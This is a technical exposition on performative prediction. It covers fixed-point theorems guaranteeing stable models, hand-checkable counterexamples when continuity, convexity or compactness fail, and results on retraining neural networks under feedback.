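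Losses with kinks, such as the absolute error for a travel time, have no gradient at some points. Brouwer's theorem can still be used indirectly to prove that a stable model exists. Adding a small penalty (δ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss makes it strongly convex, so a penalised stable model exists for every δ above 0. Because Θ is compact, some sequence of these models converges as δ shrinks to zero. The limit is stable without the penalty because the expected loss is continuous.

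In the bridge example, the penalty changes the best refit to (0.6 − 1.2θ)/δ, cut off at 0 and 1, so the graph has a steep ramp instead of a vertical drop. The ramp meets the diagonal at 0.6/(1.2 + δ), which is 0.462 for δ = 0.1 and 0.496 for δ = 0.01, and tends to ½ as δ shrinks to 0. Retraining with a convex loss therefore doesn't strictly need Kakutani's theorem. But the theorem gives the result without adding a penalty and taking a limit, and it also covers set-valued maps that don't come from minimising a loss.

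### An affine example with strong feedback

These arguments hold for any feedback strength ρ, so a stable model's existence doesn't depend on ρ < 1, the condition in the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues.

A tax office publishes a forecast θ₁ of how much firms will under-report their income and a forecast θ₂ of how many audits its inspectors will carry out. It scales both forecasts so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values it may publish, so Θ is [0, 1]², although the outcomes can fall outside that range. The loss is ½‖θ − z‖², where z is the pair of outcomes, and the average outcome is an affine function of the forecasts, Aθ + b. Affine responses are a common assumption in this field. In the credit simulations of Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, applicants lose utility in proportion to the square of any change to their features, and their best response is to shift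 each adjustable feature by a fixed multiple of its weight in the model.

On the data from θ, the expected loss of another pair θ′ is half its squared distance from Aθ + b, plus a term that doesn't depend on θ′. The best refit is therefore the point of the square nearest to Aθ + b, found by replacing any coordinate below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. As Anagnostides and colleagues point out, only the average outcome matters for this loss, so the spread of the data around it doesn't affect which model is stable. The loss has β = γ = 1. If the response shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape, then L, and hence ρ, is the largest factor by which the matrix A stretches a vector.

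Suppose that firms under-report less when they expect more audits, and that inspectors audit more when they expect more under-reporting:

average under-reporting = 1.5 − 2θ₂,
average audits = 2θ₁ − 0.5.

In matrix form, A has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), and b = (1.5, −0.5). This A turns every vector by a right angle and doubles its length, so ρ = 2. The loss is convex, the square is convex and compact, and the response is continuous, so a stable pair exists. Solving θ₁ = 1.5 − 2θ₂ and θ₂ = 2θ₁ − 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), and no point on the edge of the square is stable. Retraining doesn't converge to (0.5, 0.5), though. For example, starting from (1, 0.5), the refits go through (0.5, 1), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), then return to (1, 0.5).

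If ρ is still 2 but each forecast reinforces itself, so that each average outcome is 2θᵢ − 0.5, then each coordinate has three stable values, 0, 0.5 and 1, which combine into nine stable pairs. At (1, 1) both average outcomes are 1.5, and the pair is stable only because the office may not publish a forecast above 1. If forecasts could take any value, (0.5, 0.5) would be the only stable pair, so the other eight depend on the boundary of the square.

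Confining an unbounded problem to a compact set keeps the solutions that lie inside the set, but it can add others on the boundary, even if the original problem had no solution. When the outcome is always one unit above the forecast, as with s = b = 1 in the watch-time example, no forecast is stable, but capping forecasts at 100 makes a forecast of 100 stable. This qualifies Wood and Dall'Anese's remark that compactness is not a real limitation because an unbounded problem can be confined to a large enough compact set without changing its solutions. A developer who relies on Kakutani's theorem should therefore check whether the stable model is on the boundary of Θ and, if so, whether that boundary reflects a real constraint or just a convenient cap.

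### Stability as a Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of a game between a learner and a population that responds to the model, a correspondence that Anagnostides and colleagues also use. The learner chooses a model φ, and the population chooses a behaviour, labelled by the model θ that would provoke it. The learner minimizes R(φ, θ), the loss of φ on the resulting data D(θ). The population minimizes ‖θ − φ‖², a penalty for behaving as if some other model were in use. In equilibrium, φ is a best refit to D(θ) and θ = φ, so φ is stable.

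The population's penalty in this game is a mathematical device that need not represent anyone's goals. Sometimes people do have goals that produce the same behaviour, as when applicants weigh the cost of changing their records against the chance of a loan. But in the bank example, borrowers who default because of a high interest rate are not choosing a best response. The stable model can still be interpreted as a Nash equilibrium, since this requires only the distribution map, but that doesn't imply that the outcome is good for the borrowers or that they have agreed to it.

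Performative optima correspond to a different solution, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and accounts for the other's reaction. The bank moves first, since applicants respond to a model that is already in use. But when the bank refits the model, it takes the latest data as given, as a Nash player does with the other player's choice. This is why retraining missed the optimum in the coin example.

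John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Randomising makes each player's set of best responses convex, because any lottery between two equally good actions is equally good too. In Proposition 4.1, the convex loss makes the set of best models convex, so the learner can commit to a single model instead of randomising.

Convexity can be the difficult condition with several learners. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) applies Berge's and Kakutani's theorems to agents whose gains from changing policy are all captured by one shared function, using the policies that jointly maximise it. These policies may not form a convex set. For example, if two drivers are safe when both keep left or both keep right, each convention is a joint optimum, but averaging the two means each driver picks a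 side by tossing a coin, and they crash half the time. A proof of this kind therefore needs a separate argument for convexity, or it can use each agent's own best replies, as Nash did.

### Models that take infinitely many numbers to describe

Kakutani's theorem, as stated, covers models specified by a fixed, finite list of numbers, including any regression on a fixed set of features. The data can be far more complicated than the model, because the fixed point lies in Θ and the distribution D(θ) enters the proof only through the expected loss, which is a single number.

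Kakutani's original theorem applies only in finite-dimensional spaces, so it doesn't cover a developer who chooses directly among curves, since a curve has a value at each of infinitely many points. For example, a retailer might fit a whole demand curve without assuming a formula for it. In 1952, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended the theorem, with the same conditions, to a very broad class of infinite-dimensional spaces that includes such cases.

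Compactness becomes harder to meet, because a set of curves can be bounded and include its boundary without being compact. For example, waves of the same height but ever shorter wavelength stay within fixed bounds, yet no subsequence converges to a limiting curve. Limiting the steepness of the demand curves rules out these waves and restores compactness, provided the retailer measures the distance between two curves by their largest gap.

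The extension is also useful when the equilibrium includes a probability distribution over infinitely many models, because describing such a distribution again takes infinitely many numbers. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), a paper in economic theory, studies groups of people who interpret the world through a limited set of models, all of which may be wrong. In equilibrium, each group believes only the models in its set that best fit the data, and the data depend on how people behave. Several models may fit equally well, and these models need not form a convex set. But the equilibrium includes the distribution of each group's beliefs over the tied models, and any mixture of two such distributions is another one. The set of these distributions is therefore convex, and the theorem of Fan and Glicksberg shows that an equilibrium exists.

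## How does existence fail when continuity, convexity or compactness is missing?

The conditions in Proposition 4.1 are sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that violates one of them may still have a stable model. But none of them can be dropped, because for each condition there is an example, small enough to check by hand, that violates only that condition and has no stable model.

### A cutoff with no stable forecast

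In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a developer publishes one forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error (y − θ)². The forecast determines the outcome completely:

- y = 1 if θ < ½
- y = 0 if θ ≥ ½

This is an extreme version of the case in which doctors treat every patient whose forecast risk of illness is ½ or more. Here the treatment always works, and every untreated patient falls ill. The best refit is therefore 1 after any forecast below ½ and 0 after any other forecast. No forecast is its own best refit, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

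The interval from 0 to 1 is convex and compact, and the loss is strongly convex, but the graph of G isn't closed. It matches the bridge example's graph except that it keeps only the bottom endpoint of the vertical drop. The limit point (½, 1) is therefore missing, and the diagonal passes through the gap without meeting the graph. Changing the outcome at exactly ½ doesn't help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* sets y = 1 there, and the missing point is then (½, 0).

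No finite sensitivity L exists either. The forecasts 0.499 and 0.5 are 0.001 apart, but the data distributions they produce are 1 apart in Wasserstein distance, and the ratio of the second distance to the first grows without limit as the two forecasts get closer to the cutoff.

The example has a performative optimum at θ = ½, where the loss is 0.25, but retraining moves away from it, as in the coin example. Refitting to θ = 0 appears to cut the loss to zero, but once the developer deploys that model, every patient goes untreated and falls ill, and the loss is 1, the highest possible.

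A jump in the average outcome does not always rule out a stable forecast. Let the average outcome be *a* for forecasts below a cutoff τ and *b* for the rest. With squared error, *a* is stable if it is below τ, and *b* is stable if it is at least τ. A stable forecast is therefore missing only when b < τ ≤ a, which requires a downward jump across the cutoff. If a bank charges more above some risk score and the higher rate causes more defaults, the jump is upward and a stable forecast still exists. More generally, if raising a single forecast never lowers the average outcome, a stable forecast exists however many jumps there are. This is the simplest case of a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. Cutoffs threaten existence mainly where people act on a prediction to prevent what it predicts, as with medical treatment or extra tutoring.

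### Do real cutoffs make the data jump?

*The Stability of Online Algorithms* cites Wisconsin's public schools as evidence that such jumps occur in practice. The state's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. It labelled a student high-risk if the estimate was below 0.785 by more than a margin of about 0.03, low-risk if it was above 0.785 by more than that margin, and moderate-risk otherwise. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares students just on either side of each boundary. These students are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the boundary measures the label's effect.

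Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the upper boundary of the high-risk group, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Changing the label from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the study suggests a jump but doesn't establish one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms* overstates the result by describing the jump as an empirical finding.

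A weak effect would not be surprising, because the state recommended that schools attend first to students labeled high-risk but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. A school that tutored every student below the cutoff and none above it might well see a larger jump.

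Even a large jump at the cutoff would not necessarily make the distribution map D(θ) discontinuous, because a small change in the model relabels only a few students, just as it relabels only a few of the bank's applicants. If the estimate of 4.8 points is exactly right and the 1,888 students are spread evenly over the 0.02-wide band around the boundary, lowering every score by 0.01 would label about 944 more of them high-risk, and about 45 more would graduate.

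The data in the cutoff example jump because everyone gets the same forecast. This can also happen in a model with many features if all its weights are zero, since everyone then gets the same score and a tiny change in the intercept can move them all across the cutoff. Continuity can therefore fail at models no one would want to deploy, but Kakutani's theorem requires it throughout Θ. The developer can exclude these models by requiring a minimum positive weight on some feature that varies smoothly in the population, which keeps Θ convex.

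The people being scored can also cause jumps. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* considers applicants who know the rule exactly and change their records only if doing so gets them accepted. Each applicant either changes nothing or moves exactly to the cutoff, so the distribution of scores has a spike at the cutoff and an empty stretch below it. Real scores often lack this pattern. In a 2003 dataset of American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, the distribution appears smooth at 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them to the next half star.

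Before 2012, scores in New York's high-school exit exams bunched at the pass marks because teachers raised scores that fell just short. The bunching disappeared after a grading reform. It seems to require exact knowledge of the rule and precise control over the score, which the teachers had and most applicants don't.

There is little evidence that cutoffs produce discontinuous data, and little research on what happens if they do. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which includes experiments on lending, notes that thresholding can break the sensitivity assumption and that few researchers have studied this setting.

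### When the loss jumps instead of the data

A finite L doesn't guarantee a stable model if the loss counts wrong decisions, because this loss jumps from 0 to 1. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves this for a lender with a single cutoff, and the following numbers illustrate its argument.

Applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant with original score x repays with probability x. The lender accepts everyone with a score of at least θ. Half of the applicants never change their scores. The other half raise theirs to exactly θ if they start at most 0.2 below it. Raising a score doesn't change an applicant's chance of repaying. The sensitivity of this distribution map is only 0.2.

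If the cutoff θ is above ½, the only applicants left just below it are those who never change their scores, and they are more likely than not to repay. The lender would make fewer mistakes by lowering the cutoff to include them. If θ is ½ or less, the applicants bunched at θ are more likely than not to default, and the lender would do better by raising the cutoff just enough to exclude them. So no cutoff is stable.

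A cutoff of 0.5 would be stable if nobody adapted, and 0.6 if everybody did. *Alternative Microfoundations* shows that no cutoff is stable when the population contains any mixture of people who adapt and people who don't. If half the population adapts, a lender who retrains from 0.5 raises the cutoff in steps as small as its rounding allows, until it reaches about 0.583, and then drops it back to 0.5.

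Whether a stable model exists depends on the choice of loss as well as on the applicants' behaviour. Suppose the lender fits the intercept of a logistic curve with a fixed slope, using log loss, and accepts everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%. This loss is continuous and convex, so if the intercept has fixed upper and lower limits, Proposition 4.1 guarantees a stable model for the same applicants.

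### Losses and sets that are not convex

Continuity is not enough without convexity. As an illustration, let models φ range over the interval from −1 to 1, with the loss

ℓ(z; φ) = −φ² + zφ,

and let the data from model θ be z = cθ, for some positive c. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on φ, this loss is minus the squared distance between φ and z/2, so the developer wants to be as far from z/2 as possible. A town might choose the site of a waste plant this way, to keep it far from people's homes, while the plant's workers move closer to it.

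As a function of φ, the loss is an upside-down parabola, so its minimum is at one end of the interval. It equals −1 + cθ at φ = 1 and −1 − cθ at φ = −1. The best refits are therefore:

- G(θ) = {1} when θ < 0
- G(θ) = {−1, 1} when θ = 0
- G(θ) = {−1} when θ > 0

No model is stable. Deploying 1 leads to −1, deploying −1 leads to 1, and 0 is the worst possible fit to its own data. The graph of G is closed, but G(0) consists of two separate points, and the diagonal passes between them. The sensitivity, c, can be arbitrarily small, so existence can fail even when feedback is weak.

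Perdomo and colleagues have a similar example without the −φ² term. Their loss is linear in the model, every model from −1 to 1 fits equally well at θ = 0, and 0 is stable, although retraining from anywhere else alternates between 1 and −1. Replacing −φ² with −κφ² shows how much non-convexity it takes to remove this equilibrium. Any positive κ is enough, but the loss of model 0 on its own data is then only κ above the minimum. A slight departure from convexity can thus destroy the exact equilibrium and still leave one that is nearly as good. (Neural networks have losses that are far from convex in their parameters, so they require separate arguments.)

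The set of models can also lack convexity, for instance when a developer picks from a shortlist. In the bridge example, the chance of a jam was 0.8 − 0.6θ. Suppose the navigation service may announce only "clear" (θ = 0) or "jam" (θ = 1). The bridge jams 80% of the time when the service announces "clear" and 20% of the time when it announces "jam", so the other announcement always fits better. The service therefore keeps switching forever. A forecast of ½ would be stable, but it isn't one of the allowed announcements.

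With squared error, the feedback strength ρ is 0.6 here, so the convergence theorem would apply if Θ were convex. If the chance of a jam were 51% after "clear" and 49% after "jam", ρ would be only 0.02, but the service would still cycle. Each switch would appear to reduce errors by just two percentage points, though.

An equilibrium may not exist if the set of allowed models has no gaps but isn't convex. Developers sometimes scale a linear classifier's weights so that the weight vector has length 1, because multiplying a zero-threshold classifier's weights by a positive number doesn't change its decisions. With two weights, these vectors form a circle. If people always react so that the best-fitting direction is 10 degrees clockwise of the deployed one, no direction is stable, and retraining returns to its starting point after 36 rounds. Allowing shorter vectors fills in the circle and makes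 the set convex, which can restore an equilibrium, though not necessarily a useful one. If the loss is minus the inner product of the model's vector with the deployed vector turned by 10 degrees, the only stable model in the filled circle is the zero vector, which ignores both features.

### Sets without a bound or without their boundary

When the outcome is always z = θ + 1, as in the watch-time example with s = b = 1, no forecast on the real line is stable. But if the loss is ½(z − θ)² and forecasts must stay between 0 and 1, the best permitted refit is always 1, so 1 is the unique stable forecast and retraining reaches it in one round from any starting point. Despite being unique and quickly reached, this forecast is too low, since the outcome is 2, and it is stable only because the developer may not raise it.

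At a stable model in the interior, the slope of the loss is zero. At the forecast 1, the slope is θ − z = −1, so a higher forecast would reduce the loss if the limit allowed it. Raising the limit raises the stable forecast by the same amount and leaves its loss at ½. Adding the penalty (λ/2)θ² to the loss on the real line also produces a stable forecast, 1/λ, which is 100 for λ = 0.01 and 1,000 for λ = 0.001. In both cases, the developer's choice of limit or penalty determines the stable forecast.

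When ρ is below 1, a stable point exists even if Θ is unbounded, because the convergence theorem requires Θ to be closed and convex but not bounded. If the outcome were 0.99θ + 1, for example, θ = 100 would be stable without any bound or penalty on θ.

Even when feedback is weak, an equilibrium may not exist if the set of allowed forecasts excludes its endpoints. Forecasters who use log loss often avoid forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, because the loss is infinite if such a forecast is wrong. Suppose the set excludes both endpoints and the chance of the event is always half the forecast θ. The best refit is then θ/2, so retraining from ½ gives ¼, ⅛ and so on, approaching 0 without reaching it. Only 0 could be stable, and the set excludes it. If the developer instead allows forecasts from 0.001 to 0.999 inclusive, 0.001 becomes stable, though the event occurs only half as often as forecast.

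If the model's weights are unbounded, there may be no best refit. Suppose a feature equal to +1 or −1 perfectly separates borrowers who repay from those who default. The log loss of a logistic regression on that feature falls from 0.313 at a weight of 1 to 0.0067 at a weight of 5, and keeps falling towards zero as the weight grows. No weight minimises the loss, so G(θ), the set of best refits, is empty.

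### Letting cases at the cutoff respond in any proportion

We can repair the cutoff example by letting doctors treat any share, from none to all, of the patients whose forecast is exactly θ = ½. If a share q falls ill, the best refit is q, so G(½) expands from {0} to [0, 1]. The graph now includes the missing limit point (½, 1), and G(½) is convex. This is the same graph as in the bridge example, and ½ is stable provided the doctors treat exactly half of these patients.

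The whole interval is available here because the doctors' response, which the developer doesn't control, can vary. In the bridge example it was available because all forecasts fitted the data equally well. If the doctors treat 30% of the patients, 70% fall ill and the best refit is 0.7. The equilibrium requires them to treat half, but nothing in the example gives them a reason to do so. An equilibrium here is therefore a pair, a forecast and a response to it, and whether it ever occurs depends on the doctors.

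The same repair works for any jump in the distribution map if the data are bounded, Θ is convex and compact, and the loss is continuous and convex. At each jump, the repair allows every distribution that the map approaches from nearby models, and every mixture of these distributions. The best models for a given distribution form a convex set, and so do the allowed distributions for a given model. The Fan-Glicksberg theorem, applied to pairs of a model and a distribution, then guarantees a pair in which the model best fits the distribution and the distribution is an allowed response to the model.

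A developer who can't rely on the doctors to split the cases can approximate the split by randomising between forecasts just below and just above ½, as in the earlier medical example. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding such near-stable mixtures without assuming continuity.

### Adding noise to the score

The second repair makes the cutoff less sharp. Suppose each doctor adds an independent error to the forecast when reading it, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and treats the patient if the result is at least ½. The same formula applies if the doctors read the forecast correctly but their personal cutoffs vary around ½ in this way. The share of patients who fall ill, which is also the best refit, is

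G(θ) = Φ((½ − θ)/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This function is continuous for every positive σ, however small, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a stable forecast. Since Φ(0) = ½, that forecast is ½, and it is the only one because G decreases as θ rises.

Retraining may still fail to reach the equilibrium. G is steepest at θ = ½, where its slope has size 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.399/σ. This size is the sensitivity L, which equals ρ because squared error has β = γ = 2. Retraining is therefore a contraction only if σ is above about 0.40. In a contraction, every round shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a fixed factor.

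| Noise σ | Feedback strength ρ | Retraining from θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.99 | alternates between 0 and 1, to six decimal places |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | settles into alternating between 0.007 and 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | settles into alternating between 0.08 and 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | converges to ½ (1, 0.16, 0.75, 0.31, 0.65, 0.38, …) |

Noise of 0.4 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. With a forecast of 0.9, doctors would leave about 16% of patients untreated. A little noise is enough for a stable forecast to exist, but a developer who retrains repeatedly would see almost the same alternation as before.

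*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* repairs the lending problem in a similar way. It assumes that each applicant misjudges the cutoff by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, which spreads out the spike of applicants at the cutoff. For every positive σ, and whatever share of applicants never adapt, some cutoff is locally stable, meaning it is a local minimum or a flat point of the loss on the data it produces. Because the loss counts mistakes and is not convex, a very different cutoff might still do better on the same data.

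The assumption has some support from a field experiment in Kenya, in which an app rewarded people if it guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the exact rule tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but by widely varying amounts.

*Alternative Microfoundations* also shows that moving the cutoff by a small distance d changes the probability of any event by at most d/(2σ), and says this readily implies that retraining converges for smooth, strongly convex losses. But the convergence theorem also requires ρ < 1, so the noise must be large enough. In the hospital example, this general bound would require σ above 0.5, more than the 0.40 that is necessary.

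An institution could also add noise deliberately. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* points out that randomised decisions can increase the share of cases whose outcomes a decision-maker observes, and can improve utility and fairness. For instance, a lender would learn whether some applicants below its usual cutoff repay. But two applicants with the same score could receive different decisions.

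## Do stable models exist for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters?

A neural network passes a person's features through layers of simple units and combines the results into a prediction. Its parameters θ are the weights on the connections, and its loss is not convex in them, so Proposition 4.1 doesn't apply. For example, if the outcome always equals x, the two-weight network f(x) = awx predicts it perfectly when (a, w) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but the average of these settings, (0, 0), predicts 0 for everyone. Kakutani's theorem requires the set of best refits to be convex, and here it is not.

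A developer can avoid the non-convexity by treating the prediction function as the model, instead of the weights that compute it. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights as the model and look for a setting that no small change improves, even if a very different setting would fit better.

### From weights to predictions

The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, and people usually react to predictions rather than weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore lets the data depend on the prediction function f, so the distribution map becomes D(f). The squared error ½(f(x) − y)² is strongly convex in the prediction f(x), regardless of how the network computes it.

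They measure the distance ‖f − f′‖ between two functions by the root-mean-square difference between their predictions in the base population, before any deployment. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The data vary smoothly with the predictions: χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ Λ‖f − f′‖² for some constant Λ.
- No kind of person becomes too rare: ‖f − f′‖² is at most C times the mean squared difference between f and f′ on the data from any model.
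- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The slope of the loss in the prediction is never larger than M.

Here χ² is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, the sum over outcomes of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability. If a coin's probability of heads changes from 70% to 74%, the divergence is 0.04²/0.7 + 0.04²/0.3, or about 0.0076.

If the set of available prediction functions is convex, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between two functions by at most √(CΛ)·M/γ. When this bound is below 1, Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that exactly one prediction function is stable and that retraining converges to it, although many settings of the weights may compute that function. The conference version of the theorem omitted the convexity assumption, which they added in a correction.

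The corrected theorem also requires the set of functions to include its limits. Otherwise retraining can approach a function outside the set, as it did when the allowed forecasts excluded 0 and 1.

The chi-squared condition is also demanding, because the divergence is infinite if D(f′) contains records that have no probability under D(f). The condition rules out, for example, a finite population in which every applicant reports a slightly higher income after each new model.

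Mofakhami and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance can't replace chi-squared in their convergence theorem. In their example, the model multiplies a tiny feature by a huge slope, so a tiny shift in the feature changes the predictions a lot. If u is the rescaled slope, the best fit to the data it produces is 3.75/u, so retraining from 1.5 alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 however low the sensitivity is. A stable model exists at u = √3.75 ≈ 1.94, but retraining doesn't reach it.

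### A network that predicts loan defaults

Mofakhami and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit dataset with 11 features per applicant. A network with six hidden units predicted default, and an applicant with prediction f(x) was rejected with probability f(x) + δ. In the simulation, rejected applicants replaced their easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of another person chosen at random, and kept the rest, such as monthly income. Predictions ranged from 0 to 1 − δ, and the label for a default was 1 − δ instead of 1, so that the rejection probability never exceeded 1.

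If the changeable features are independent of the others, this behaviour has Λ = C = 1/δ. With M = 1 − δ and γ = 1, the multiplier is (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ is above ½.

That calculation assumes a convex set of functions, so Mofakhami and colleagues prove a second result for sets that aren't convex. It assumes that the loss is squared error and that, whichever model is in use, some network comes within ε of the true average outcome for each set of features. Let f* be the function that would be stable if the developer could choose any function. If the multiplier is below ½, retraining ends up within a fixed multiple of ε of f*. In the credit simulation, this requires δ above ⅔. With the simulation's constants, their bound gives a multiple of about 5 for δ = 0.9 and about 45 for δ = 0.7.

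The retraining experiments used δ values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The theory predicts convergence at 0.7 and 0.9 but leaves 0.1 and 0.4 open, and the reported results are consistent with this. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also converged at the two higher values.

The feedback in the convergent cases is weak, though. δ cancels out of the formula for the new population: the density of applicants with features x is the base density times 1 − f(x) + f̄, where f̄ is the average prediction for people with the same unchangeable features. Since predictions differ by at most 1 − δ, the density of any kind of applicant differs from its base density by at most 10% when δ = 0.9 and at most 30% when δ = 0.7.

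The experiment also doesn't show that the final network is exactly stable. Each refit used gradient descent, which can stop at a local minimum. The plots track the loss, which can level off while individual predictions are still changing.

### Existence by Schauder's theorem

Strong feedback can push the multiplier above 1, where the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee a stable function. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved existence without this limit on the multiplier in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, a paper mainly about the speed of convergence. They used Juliusz Schauder's 1930 theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinitely many dimensions under the same conditions.

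Their conditions are close to the four above, but also limit how much more common any kind of person can become. They require the set of prediction functions to be convex and compact.

Let g be the best refit to D(f) and g′ the best refit to D(f′). The main step is to show that g and g′ are close when f and f′ are. Write E_f for the average over D(f), and ℓ′(g) for the slope of the loss at the prediction g(x). Because the set of functions is convex, the developer could move g a little way towards g′ without leaving it. Since g is already the best fit to D(f), this can't reduce the loss, so

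E_f[(g′ − g)ℓ′(g)] ≥ 0.

Strong convexity makes the slope rise at a rate of at least γ between g and g′, which gives

E_f[(g′ − g)ℓ′(g′)] ≥ γE_f[(g′ − g)²].

On D(f′) the best fit is g′, so moving it towards g can't help either, and the average of the same quantity, (g′ − g)ℓ′(g′), is at most zero there. It is therefore at least γE_f[(g′ − g)²] on one distribution and at most zero on the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two averages can differ by at most M times the root-mean-square of g′ − g on D(f) times √χ²(D(f′), D(f)). Dividing both sides by γ and by that root-mean-square leaves

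√E_f[(g′ − g)²] ≤ (M/γ)√χ²(D(f′), D(f)).

As f′ approaches f, the right-hand side goes to zero, so g′ approaches g. Retraining is therefore continuous, and Schauder's theorem gives a stable prediction function. The constant Λ must be finite but need not be small.

### The shape of the set of networks

Schauder's theorem can cover linear regressions with capped weights because they form a convex and compact set of functions, but neural networks generally don't form a convex set. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute max(0, x) or max(0, −x). It can't compute their average, |x|/2, because that function slopes on both sides of zero, while a network with one ReLU unit is flat on one side of its kink.

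A larger network can compute |x|/2, but averaging networks of that larger size creates the same difficulty. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the set of functions that networks of a fixed size can compute is never convex, provided the networks have at least one hidden layer and use any of the usual activation functions.

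The set of functions that a network of fixed size can compute is not convex, because it has too few centres. A function in the set is a centre if the straight lines from it to all other functions in the set stay inside the set. The number of linearly independent centres is at most the number of weights. If the set were convex, every function in it would be a centre, but the set contains infinitely many linearly independent functions.

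For common units such as ReLU and the sigmoid, networks of a fixed size don't form a convex set even if a small error is allowed. However large the tolerance ε, some average of these networks differs from every one of them by more than ε at some input. This result requires unlimited weights. If an average differs from every network by 0.01, multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 increases that gap to 10. The theorem doesn't rule out a small gap for large networks whose predictions must stay between 0 and 1.

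Networks of a fixed size can also approach functions that they cannot compute. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute an ever steeper ramp, which approaches a sudden step in root-mean-square distance, but no network of continuous units can compute the step itself. If the step fits the data best, no network is optimal, and the weights grow without limit as the fit improves. Petersen and colleagues show that capping the weights solves this problem because it makes the set of functions compact. The capped set still isn't always convex. With weights no larger than 1, one-unit ReLU networks can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), but no one-unit network can compute their average, |x|/2. Petersen and colleagues note that if the set were both convex and compact, Schauder's theorem would guarantee a fixed point for training.

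Without convexity, a stable network may not exist even when feedback is weak. Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, x = 1 and x = −1, and predicts their risk of illness with

f(x) = a·max(0, wx),

where a is between 0 and 1 and w between −1 and 1. The product wx is positive for at most one group, so the network predicts zero risk for the other. Doctors give more treatment to patients with higher predicted risk, and the chance of illness is 0.5 − 0.2f(x).

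If the network predicts a positive risk for one group, that group's illness rate falls below 50%, while the untreated group's rate is 50%. With squared error, the best refit predicts 0.5 for the untreated group and 0 for the other, and the next refit reverses this. If the network predicts 0 for everyone, both groups have a rate of 50%, and the best refit predicts 0.5 for one group or the other. So no network is stable. The multiplier is only about 0.44, and every condition of the convergence theorem holds except convexity, so this is a counterexample to the uncorrected version.

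With a second hidden unit, the hospital can predict the two risks separately, and predicting 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417, for everyone is then stable. Larger networks generally help in the same way, because they can approximate f* more closely. But a network can be close to f* without being stable. For real networks, the second theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues therefore guarantees only that retraining ends up near f*, and only when feedback is weak. The predictions may keep changing within that neighbourhood.

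A developer can recover an exact equilibrium by averaging the predictions of many networks. If the weights are capped, these averages and their limits form a convex, compact set, so Schauder's theorem applies as long as its other conditions hold on this larger set. In the hospital example, one network predicts 0.833 for the first group and 0 for the second, and another does the reverse. Their average predicts 0.417 for everyone.

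The weights may keep changing even after the predictions settle. Petersen and colleagues show that two networks can compute almost the same function even though no weights that produce the first function are close to any weights that produce the second. Developers should therefore check whether retraining has converged by comparing predictions between rounds rather than weights.

### First-order stability

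The second way round non-convexity keeps the weights as the model and asks less of them. A model θ is first-order stable if no small feasible change improves it, to first order, on the data it produces:

∇R(θ, θ)·(θ′ − θ) ≥ 0 for every θ′ in Θ.

As before, the gradient treats the data as fixed. At a first-order stable model in the interior of Θ, the gradient is zero. On the boundary, it may be non-zero as long as the loss falls only in directions that lead out of Θ.

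Such a model exists under mild conditions. The proof uses the same map T as for convex losses, which takes a gradient step to θ − η∇R(θ, θ) and then moves to the nearest point of Θ.

Suppose Θ is convex and compact, the data are bounded and vary continuously with θ, and the gradient of the loss is continuous in both the data and the model. Then ∇R(θ, θ) is continuous in θ. Projection onto the nearest point of Θ is continuous because Θ is convex, as Khorsandi and colleagues prove in an appendix. The map T, which takes a gradient step and then projects back onto Θ, is therefore a continuous map from Θ to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem T(θ) = θ for some θ.

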